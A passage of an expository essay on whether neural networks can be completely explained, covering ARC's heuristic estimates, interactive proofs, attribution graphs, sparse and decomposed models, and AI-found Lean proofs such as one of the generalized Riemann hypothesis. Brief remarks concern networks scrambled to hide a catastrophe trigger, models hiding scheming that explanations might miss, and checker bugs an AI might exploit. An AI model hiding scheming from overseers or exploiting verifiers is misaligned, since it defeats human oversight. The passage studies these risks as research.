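In ARC's version, V may accept some circuits that do have such an input. A stricter V that accepted only circuits without one would give short, quickly checkable evidence for a claim about exponentially many inputs. That would imply that NP equals coNP, which most experts doubt. If ARC's V accepts a circuit, we learn that the circuit has unusual structure, but it could still have such an input. The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone can find π with a feasible amount of computation.

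Later in 2025, J. Dunbar and Scott Aaronson proposed replacing the random circuits with wide random neural networks, which would bring the conjecture closer to the systems ARC wants to explain.

### When a new fact overturns the estimate

One new fact can overturn a heuristic argument, but not a valid proof. If we presume that whether n + 1 is prime is independent of whether n is, we again predict about 6,200 pairs of primes below a million. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

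The same thing could happen with an estimate of a network's safety. In an example from ARC, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it, whereas direct sampling would take about 10^18. But if something in the network triggers all three conditions together, the true probability could be as high as 10^-6, a trillion times the estimate. Three million direct tests would probably reveal an error that large, but they would probably miss a true probability of 10^-10, which is still a hundred million times the estimate.

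ARC accepts that any particular heuristic argument may be wrong, but argues that when one fails, a better argument explains the failure and can be given to the estimator as advice. For consecutive numbers, the advice is that one of them is always even. This is a good reason to expect that estimates can improve, but people relying on today's estimate still can't know whether it misses an important connection. Sampling at least has a known chance of misleading us when its assumptions hold.

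Someone could also hide the missing connection on purpose. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that no polynomial-time observer can learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. ARC concedes that reading the finished weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless, and plans to watch the training instead, recording each structure as it forms. But it says it doesn't yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

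Ordinary training could cause a related problem. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi points out that an explanation has to cover any hidden scheming by the model, even when the scheming doesn't affect its performance. An explanation that only has to account for good performance could leave the scheming out.

The director of ARC thinks it very likely that "it is in principle possible to explain how GPT-5.6 works", but gives less than even odds that finding such an explanation would take little more work than training the model did. The amount of work matters more to a laboratory, because an explanation that takes too much work to find won't improve any estimate.

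### Checking a stronger computer with random questions

In an interactive proof, a prover with a lot of computing power tries to convince a checker with very little that a claim is true. The checker asks random questions, which makes it hard for the prover to defend a false claim.

Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple check of this sort in 1977. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The checker chooses a random list r of 10,000 numbers, computes A × (B × r), and compares it with C × r. This takes 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion to repeat the original calculation. If any entry of C is wrong and each number in r is chosen from a million possible values, the two results have at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching.

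A verifier can even check a claim about every input by asking random questions. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced the sum-check protocol, which works on polynomials. Suppose the prover claims that the values of f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy add up to 9 over the four inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up f over both values of y, leaving x open, and sends the result, 7x + 1. The checker sees that this is 1 when x = 0 and 8 when x = 1, which makes 9.
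2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, for which 7x + 1 is 36. The prover sends a formula for f(5, y), which is 16y + 10. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 10 and 26, which make 36.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 3, for which 16y + 10 is 58, and calculates f(5, 3) directly. It is 58, so the checker accepts.

If the true total were not 9, the prover would have to send a wrong formula in the first step to make the values add up to 9. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the wrong formula would almost certainly give a wrong value at a random x. The prover would then have to send another wrong formula to match that value, and the checker would almost certainly discover this by calculating f directly.

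With 1,000 variables, 1,000 rounds would cover all 2^1000 inputs. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which covers the housing office's claim that no acceptable choice of students exists. The protocol makes such a claim feasible to check, but the prover still has to know the answer, and for most functions of 1,000 variables nobody knows how to get it without something like adding up 2^1000 values.

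### Correct outputs and explanations

For neural networks, these methods have mainly produced proofs about single runs. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang combined the sum-check protocol with cryptography to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output. The proof took less than 15 minutes to generate and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Because it didn't reveal the weights, a company could use such a proof to show customers that it had run the model it promised.

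A proof that a particular model produced a particular output covers only that output and doesn't explain it. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, such a proof could show that the bank ran the same model for this applicant as for everyone else, but not whether the rejection was due to the applicant's debts or surname. Someone who already has the weights could learn just as much by running the model again.

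A model can also try to prove that its answer is right, which is different from proving that the answer came from its weights. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues trained a model to do this for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If the model answers 6 for 12 and 18, a checker can confirm that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 18 − 12, so any number that divides both must also divide 6. This proves that 6 is the greatest common divisor, whether the model calculated it or memorised it.

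An interactive proof could still help once someone has found an explanation. For example, a prover could carry out the calculation in one of Gross and colleagues' compact proofs and convince a weaker computer that the resulting bound on accuracy is correct. The bound would cover every input, but setting up the calculation would still require knowing which details of the network it can safely leave out.

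## How much of a language model has been explained so far?

Nobody has yet explained a whole language model, even a small one. Researchers have explained part of what some models do on particular prompts. They have also traced a few simple behaviours in models trained to be easier to understand.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model it had released five months earlier. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts by building a replacement model. Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the layers of neurons using units called features. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on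 a typical token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas.

The replacement is an imperfect copy. In a smaller, 18-layer test model, the best transcoder led to the same next token as the original about half the time on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was about 22%.

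To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's error at each layer to the copy as an "error node" and take the attention patterns directly from the original model. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the error nodes and attention patterns remain unexplained.

An attribution graph shows how the features in this corrected copy affect one another and the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the less important ones, and people group features with similar meanings by hand. When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" more directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language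 Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are all successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic says a person needs a few hours to understand each circuit, even when the prompt has only tens of words. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year and a half and produce roughly 250 satisfying accounts. Other researchers can now make such graphs with an open software library, *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

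Graphs with fewer nodes are easier to read but account for less of the model's computation. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that no important influence came from error nodes or from nodes left out. The default level of pruning left 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

Sometimes the graph misses the most interesting step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options, of which B was 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that depended on attention. They also asked Haiku for malware in a request written in scrambled letters, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers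 couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Ameisen and colleagues measured faithfulness by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether other features changed as the graphs predicted. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs ranked the effects perfectly. They also made matching changes in the original and the corrected copy. The two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew with each layer until the sizes of the effects in the copy were badly wrong. Errors also compounded in Gross and colleagues' proofs about toy models.

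Each graph is a local explanation because it covers a single prompt. Coverage was widest for addition, where Ameisen and colleagues examined all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku estimates the size of the answer, while another computes its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. When the researchers looked only at features active on these sums, they could interpret most of the connections between those features. This explanation still covers only a given list of inputs, although that list makes up the entire task.

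### Models trained to be easier to read

Another approach is to train a model that is simpler inside. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they fixed every other part of the model at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well.

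The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the entire model, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

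Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the list's nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If this explanation is right, the average should fall as the list gets longer, and the model should eventually close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found that it does, and that dense models of similar ability make the same mistake. This is better evidence than reproducing the model's usual answers, because the explanation predicted a failure on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

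Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. A much more serious limitation is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Matching a dense model that costs $10 million to train would therefore cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as capable as the best dense ones, and they have trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models readable.

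They measured faithfulness on each task's own inputs, so these results also cover only those inputs. Performance held up when they fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, but collapsed when they removed the circuit itself. They acknowledge that full confidence would require a stricter test.

To learn about dense models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type. This shows that the translation works for one feature, but the two models may still compute other things differently.

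Later work suggests that the benefit extends to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike in dense models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, among models built to be interpretable, larger ones separate human concepts more cleanly. This is the company's claim about its own approach, and separating concepts cleanly doesn't give a complete account of what the model does with them.

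### Splitting up the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition takes a trained dense model and splits each table of weights into a sum of simpler tables, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any particular input. Each simpler table responds to one pattern in the activations and writes one pattern to the output.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 parts in use, and the model needed around 205 of them for a typical token. They didn't decompose the tables that convert tokens into activations and back, which hold more than half of the parameters. When they kept only the parts that seemed to matter for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. With all the parts switched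 on, the figure was 82%.

Bushnaq and colleagues require the model's output to stay the same whichever of the unimportant parts are on, off or partly on. There are far too many combinations to try, so they use a search algorithm to look for the most damaging ones. Testing only with all the unimportant parts off would not be enough, because someone could invent a separate part for every sentence in the training data, designed to give the right output for that sentence, and call all the other parts unimportant. This would pass the test perfectly, but the result would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the model.

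This made a large difference when they examined how the model continues "The princess lost". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and they found six parts that seemed to explain this. Four carry the information that a princess is female, and two detect the verb "lost" and suggest that a pronoun will follow. With only these six parts on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when the search algorithm could switch other parts back on, it reduced the probability to less than 0.0005.

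The six parts are enough to produce the word, but they don't explain why other parts of the model fail to produce a different one. By including the search, Bushnaq and colleagues found an explanation with 150 parts, and under the same attack the probability of "her" was still 0.443. This explanation did much better than the six parts, but it was too complicated for them to interpret fully, and they did not attempt to understand every part. So even for one word from a small model, the explanation they could follow failed the test.

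The test may be too strict, since the search can exploit random interference from parts of the model that normally do nothing. When the researchers let the search run for 160 steps instead of 20, it did about 30 times as much damage to the decomposed model's predictions, by their measure. They don't know how much resistance to demand, but they suggest requiring the explanation to survive the changes someone might realistically make to the model.

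If an explanation does pass, the parts needed for one input don't disturb the output on another, so researchers can more easily combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of many. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to approach a complete account of a model this way, though they are unsure whether their current decomposition is robust enough.

### Does it work on larger models?

In a May 2026 post carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), the same team wrote that parameter decomposition was more or less ready for models people care about. A comparison published in September, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), was less encouraging. It tested the method on one table of weights from each of three models. On the two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B (about two and eight billion parameters), an AI judge found almost nothing in common among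 the inputs that activated a given part.

Cao and colleagues' own method did much better. It learns from each table's output instead of the model's final output, and ties every part to a feature in the activations. They used it to decompose all 72 weight tables of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. GPT-2 small is the largest of these models that anyone has decomposed in full, with nearly twice as many parameters as the model Bushnaq and colleagues used.

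Cao and colleagues then looked for the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for picking the right name. They recovered parts that match several of the circuit's known steps. Removing one pair of parts from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern of a head that helps the model rule out the repeated name. This is direct evidence of faithfulness for that step, but they say they only partly understand several of the other parts.

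They also dropped the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Their results therefore show that the parts are readable and that editing them has fairly targeted effects, but not that a short explanation built from those parts would survive the attack that defeated the six-part explanation of "her".

### AI as interpreter and judge

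Labelling the 442,368 parts at one minute each would take one person more than three years of full-time work. Researchers therefore use language models to suggest labels and to judge whether a part has a coherent meaning.

Cao and colleagues used an intruder test. The judge sees four pieces of text that activate one part of the model and one that activates a different part, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For their own method, the judge was right 68% of the time on GPT-2 small, 62% on Gemma and 57% on Qwen. For the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, the figures on the same models were 37%, 20% and 22%.

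A high score means the texts have something in common, but the judge doesn't have to say what it is or predict what the part does to the output. Cao and colleagues partly filled this gap with a second test. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder, found the feature that each part affected most, and asked the judge whether the part and the feature had similar meanings. Their method scored higher than random pairings on all three models. But both tests compare meanings, and neither checks a full explanation of a behaviour.

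Automatic labels can also be wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues found that theirs had missed some parts that respond mainly to the beginning of a text. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable, but people made mistakes too. They thought a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was for any sum that ends in 5, and noticed the error only because they could plot the feature's response to every sum. Nobody can make such a plot for a feature related to, say, refusing a request.

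Cao and colleagues used AI to write code and help analyse data, but not to interpret their results. Gao and colleagues think that explaining complex behaviours in more capable models may require automation, because the circuits would be extremely large.

### Should researchers still try to explain everything?

Leo Gao's team at OpenAI still aims to understand a model's computations fully. Their main evidence is that enlarging a sparse model without changing the number of non-zero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret. They want to build readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, hoping that the same kinds of circuit also appear in the most advanced models.

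Bushnaq and colleagues have some evidence that a model has a definite set of parts. They ran their method four times, allowing eight times as many parts in the largest run as in the smallest, and every run used between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features they were given, however many there were. The stable number suggests that the parts belong to the model and are not products of the method. It doesn't prove that only one explanation is correct, since even much smaller networks can have thousands of explanations that pass the same test.

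In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues turned to partial methods aimed at particular tasks. The Dallas example supports this choice, since a partial account was enough to show that Haiku used an intermediate step involving Texas. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest training a sparse model to match a frontier model only on an important subject, such as deception or refusal, which would take much less computation than matching it on everything.

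A partial account can show that a mechanism is present much more easily than it can show that nothing else matters. Someone who wants to know whether a model ever deceives its users needs the second kind of claim. The six parts that produced "her" looked like a complete explanation until Bushnaq and colleagues tested what it left out.

Others reject mechanistic interpretability itself, as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott did in their May 2025 essay *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. Gao and colleagues concede that the critics could be right, because capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They also say understanding a frontier model across all its training data is prohibitively expensive.

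The results from 2026 don't settle the dispute. One method of decomposition did badly on larger models, but another produced readable parts from the same weights, so the failure was at least partly due to the first method. Finding readable parts is only a first step, though, and a model with billions of parameters will have far more of them than the small one did. Before moving to larger models, people who want a complete account could try to explain all 150 parts behind the word "her".

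## Is an explanation that only machines can check a form of understanding?

Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't follow all 150 parts of their explanation for a single word. A complete explanation of a large model might have millions of parts, written by one machine and checked by another. Even if it were correct, it isn't obvious that anyone would understand the model. Mathematicians have argued about a similar question since 1976, when the four color theorem became the first famous theorem to be proved with a computer's help.

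### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by listing well over a thousand arrangements of regions. Every map contains at least one of them, but none can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so there is no such map. Checking the arrangements took a computer more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat the work by hand.

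Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, which means that a person can take it in and check it from beginning to end. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof. People believed the theorem partly because they believed the machine had worked properly, which is an empirical belief, like trust in a telescope. Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician, Simon, whose results are so reliable that people start to accept "Simon says" in place of proofs too long for them to follow. An appeal to a computer has the same form, even if we have better reasons to trust the computer.

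In *Computer Proof*, Paul Teller (1980) replied that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof, so only the method of checking had changed. In *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof*, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980) replied that the empirical element wasn't new, since anyone who accepts a long calculation already assumes that whoever did it was reliable.

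These replies are convincing about whether we can know that the theorem is true, but they don't help someone who wants to know *why* it is true. Later work mostly improved the checking. In 1997 Neil Robertson and colleagues reduced the list to 633 arrangements, still too many to check by hand. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that every step of a formal proof has been checked against the basic rules of logic, normally by computer. With Gonthier's proof, people had to trust one general-purpose checker instead of a program written for this theorem.

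### What the checker certifies

The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis is far longer. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. The original hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to n differs by not much more than √n from what we would expect if each number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime. The generalized version gives similar precision for, say, the primes that end in 7. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came without a written paper and consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean code. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it.

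Lean's kernel, the small program at its centre, checks each step of a proof and accepts it only if the rules of logic allow it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

Checkers can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, produced with AI assistance. It passed Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of a second checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that this took a different bug in each program. To guard against such bugs, two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is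 consistent. The compiler could still introduce an error (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*), so the two checkers use different programming languages. Breitner, who wrote one of them, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to (2026, *Riemann con leche*).

Tymoczko could still say that our confidence rests partly on experience with machines. But our confidence in human readers also rests partly on experience with them, and they seem to do worse. On the day Alpöge released the code, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had already spent months on it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within about eight hours, readers who checked Masullo's proof with AI models had told Vakil of problems.

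### Is it the right statement?

The checkers certify that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, who writes the blog Xena, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and a careless version of the theorem that allows 0 is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the checkers would accept the proof.

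People had written the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The generalized statements came with the release, so someone had to read those too. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. All the statements together take up only twenty-odd lines.

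Other statements are much harder to confirm. Buzzard reports that a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library, Mathlib. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

The same difficulty would arise with a network. It is easy to state formally that the output is always the largest of the four numbers, but not that the model never deceives its users. Someone would have to define deception in terms of tokens or activations, and no checker could verify that the definition was right. Relying on a readable summary would not be safe either, because the summary could differ from the checked explanation. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes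 result does not correspond to the written proof published with it.

### The declaration by 25 Fields medallists

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. They fear that AI companies racing to solve such problems as a benchmark will produce a mass of true-or-false answers that nobody has time to absorb.

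De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which lets people see what makes the theorem true. They explain that a logical proof used to work as a proxy for understanding because no mathematician could have written an enormously complicated one without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. An AI can now produce a logical proof without also producing an intelligible one.

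More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, but some mathematicians have other priorities. Hales, who used a computer to help prove the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, values the reliability of mathematics above all. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The other respondent, M. Levent Doğan, points out that universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for output. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of credit that new proofs have earned.

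Interpretability research could have the same problem. If researchers scored explanations only by the bounds they prove, an AI might keep improving the bounds while nobody learned anything about the network.

### Shortening the proof afterwards

People can sometimes make an unreadable proof readable. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades. Aaronson reports that the three wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, and that they had then verified, simplified and clarified the proof. The best earlier method was slower only by a factor that stays below 5 for any network a computer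 could store, so the result is valuable mostly for its ideas, which would be worth little if nobody could read them.

The Riemann proof also shrank quickly. On the day it was released, Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and put this one last (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge soon admitted that he had let the proof grow partly as a joke, and bet that most of it was unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in a little over five weeks. They also posted a more readable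 edition of 300,000 lines.

Accounts in ordinary mathematical language followed, but they are incomplete. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, reduces the original hypothesis to thirteen statements it does not prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that leaves out one arithmetic bound. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* summarises the argument in three sentences, as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood transformations. The readable accounts lack the hard estimate, and people still depend on Lean for that part. Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and that may yet prove true of the estimate.

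We can't tell much from the length of the first correct explanation about how short a later one could be. But an explanation of a network may not shrink as much. The Riemann proof uses decades of theory that mathematicians had already named and organised, and nobody has done this for the features of a language model. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, a shorter explanation would also leave out many of the facts the network uses.

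### Would anyone understand the network?

If understanding requires one person to follow the explanation and see how its parts fit together, which is a demanding standard, nobody would understand a network whose explanation is too long to read. Nguyen gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose proof takes up thousands of pages and is too much for any one mathematician to fully absorb. Understanding can also be partial. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on the proof. Someone can learn the outline of a proof from a talk without being able to check its hardest step.

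Understanding could instead mean being able to answer questions with whatever tools are available. An engineer with a good search program might ask why a model refused a harmless request and find the few relevant parts of the long explanation in seconds, without reading the rest. But anyone with the weights and a computer can already answer any question about what the model does on one input, so the explanation adds something only if it answers questions that would otherwise take too many runs. For the number-picking networks, one such question was whether the order of the numbers matters. The engineer must also be able to notice when an answer is wrong, rather than take whatever the software returns on trust.

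A group might also understand something that no single member understands. Specialists understood different parts of the classification proof and relied on one another for the rest. Similarly, people might read the parts of a network that concern deception, while AI systems, which already label parts of models, keep track of the others. This seems a reasonable extension of how mathematicians work, as long as people can ask about any part and follow the answer. If nobody could make sense of most parts, even one at a time, it would be more accurate to say that people trust the explanation than that they share in understanding it.

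The ability standard is probably the most useful of these for networks because we can test it. We can choose the questions, set a time limit and compare people who have the explanation with people who have only the weights.

### Which uses need a human reader?

Predicting a network's behavior doesn't require a person who understands the explanation. A computer can run the network on a single input, and a program could use the explanation to predict the network's behavior on many inputs at once. Gao and colleagues worked out from their bracket-counting circuit that the model would fail on long lists, but a program with the same explanation could have reached that conclusion.

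Repairing a network requires a person to read at least the part that might be at fault, because somebody has to decide what counts as a fault. Once a fault is known, a program could find the components behind it, change them and test whether anything else broke. But the film-review model that relied on actors' names might have given mostly accurate verdicts. An accuracy test would then have found nothing to repair, though a person who read how the model worked could still have objected to its use of the names.

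If the required property is precise, a person may need to read very little to be assured that a system has it. Someone who wants proof that a control system never leaves a safe range has to read the formal statement and have good reason to trust the checker, but can skip the proof, however long it is. When nobody can state the property formally, as with deception, people have to examine the explanation themselves or rely on an AI system to do it. They also have to examine it for dangers nobody has thought of, because a checker tests only the property it is given.

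## Which guarantees about understanding a network say something, and which are idle?

A developer can tell a customer that somebody has confirmed a property of a network, or only that somebody could confirm it. What the second assurance guarantees depends on what "could" means, and philosophers of mathematics have argued about that since the 1970s.

### Dummett, Wright and "in principle"

Michael Dummett, who used Wang's paradox against strict finitism, held that a statement can't be true if nobody could ever recognise it as true. Realists, by contrast, think statements are true or false whether or not anyone could find out. For mathematics, Dummett required only decidability in principle, meaning that some finite procedure would settle the question. Dummett (1975), in *Wang's Paradox*, calls this the traditional concession, which allows the procedure to be too long for "even the whole human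 race in collaboration" to carry out.

Dubucs and Marion (2002), in *Radical anti-realism and substructural logics*, explain why the concession is awkward, starting from a postscript that Dummett wrote in 1972. A realist can agree that every truth must be knowable, but add that the knower may be a hypothetical being with greater powers than ours. Dummett has to reply that the knower must be one of us. But no person could work through a proof of 10^100 lines, so anyone who counts such a proof as within our reach is also relying on a hypothetical being.

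In 1982 the philosopher Crispin Wright argued that strict finitism is the natural outcome of Dummett's own premises. Once we ignore how long people live, how fast they think and how much they remember, there is no natural place to stop idealizing. Dummett wanted to stop at finite procedures, but we can just as easily describe a being who checks the first case in one second, the second in half a second, the third in a quarter, and so on, finishing infinitely many cases in two seconds. Neither this being nor someone who could read 10^100 lines exists. Wright concluded only that nobody had refuted strict finitism, not that it is correct. Pataut notes that the same complaint has led other philosophers to change the rules of logic instead.

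*Antirealism, Strict Finitism and Structural Rules* considers the reply that if we have a method that works over a range we can survey, we have settled how to apply it everywhere in principle, which is enough to give our statements meaning. This seems right. Someone who can add three-digit numbers knows what it would be to add two numbers with a billion digits. We also have to understand the claim that a language model never fails on any input before we can complain that nobody could check it. But we can understand a claim without knowing whether it is true.

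Dubucs and Marion also point out that "in principle" removes the difference between checking a proof and finding one. Anyone who can check whether a string of symbols is a proof could in principle find one by checking every string in alphabetical order. With a keyboard of 100 characters, there are 10^2000 strings of 1,000 characters to check. So Dubucs and Marion think that Dummett's side should require people to be able to produce the proof in practice, not merely to recognise it when shown it. Similarly, being able to recognise a correct explanation of a network is little help to a laboratory that has no feasible way of getting one.

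### When is a guarantee idle?

A guarantee is *idle* for an agent if nothing the agent can feasibly do, with the resources it has or could get, would turn out differently if the guarantee were false. The things it can do might include running a test, doing a calculation or attempting a repair.

One guarantee is that running a language model on every input of 1,000 tokens would reveal any failure. If the model uses a trillion weights for each token, at roughly two operations per weight, one run takes 2 × 10^15 operations. A laboratory that used as much computation as the largest known training run could test about 250 billion of the 10^5000 possible inputs. Those tests would give the same results whether the guarantee was true or false, so the guarantee is idle for that laboratory. The corresponding guarantee about the number-picking networks of Gross and colleagues wasn't idle, because they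 ran every input.

"Differently" has to include a difference in probability that the agent would care about. If a model fails on one input in 10^18, the laboratory's 250 billion tests have about a one-in-four-million chance of finding a failure, which is too small for anyone to plan around.

A true theorem couldn't have been false, so to test a mathematical guarantee we can ask what someone who doesn't know whether the theorem is true should expect to see if it is true and if it is false. Suppose someone proves that a search will finish within 10^120 steps. A team that can run 10^27 steps should expect to see an unfinished search whether or not the theorem is true.

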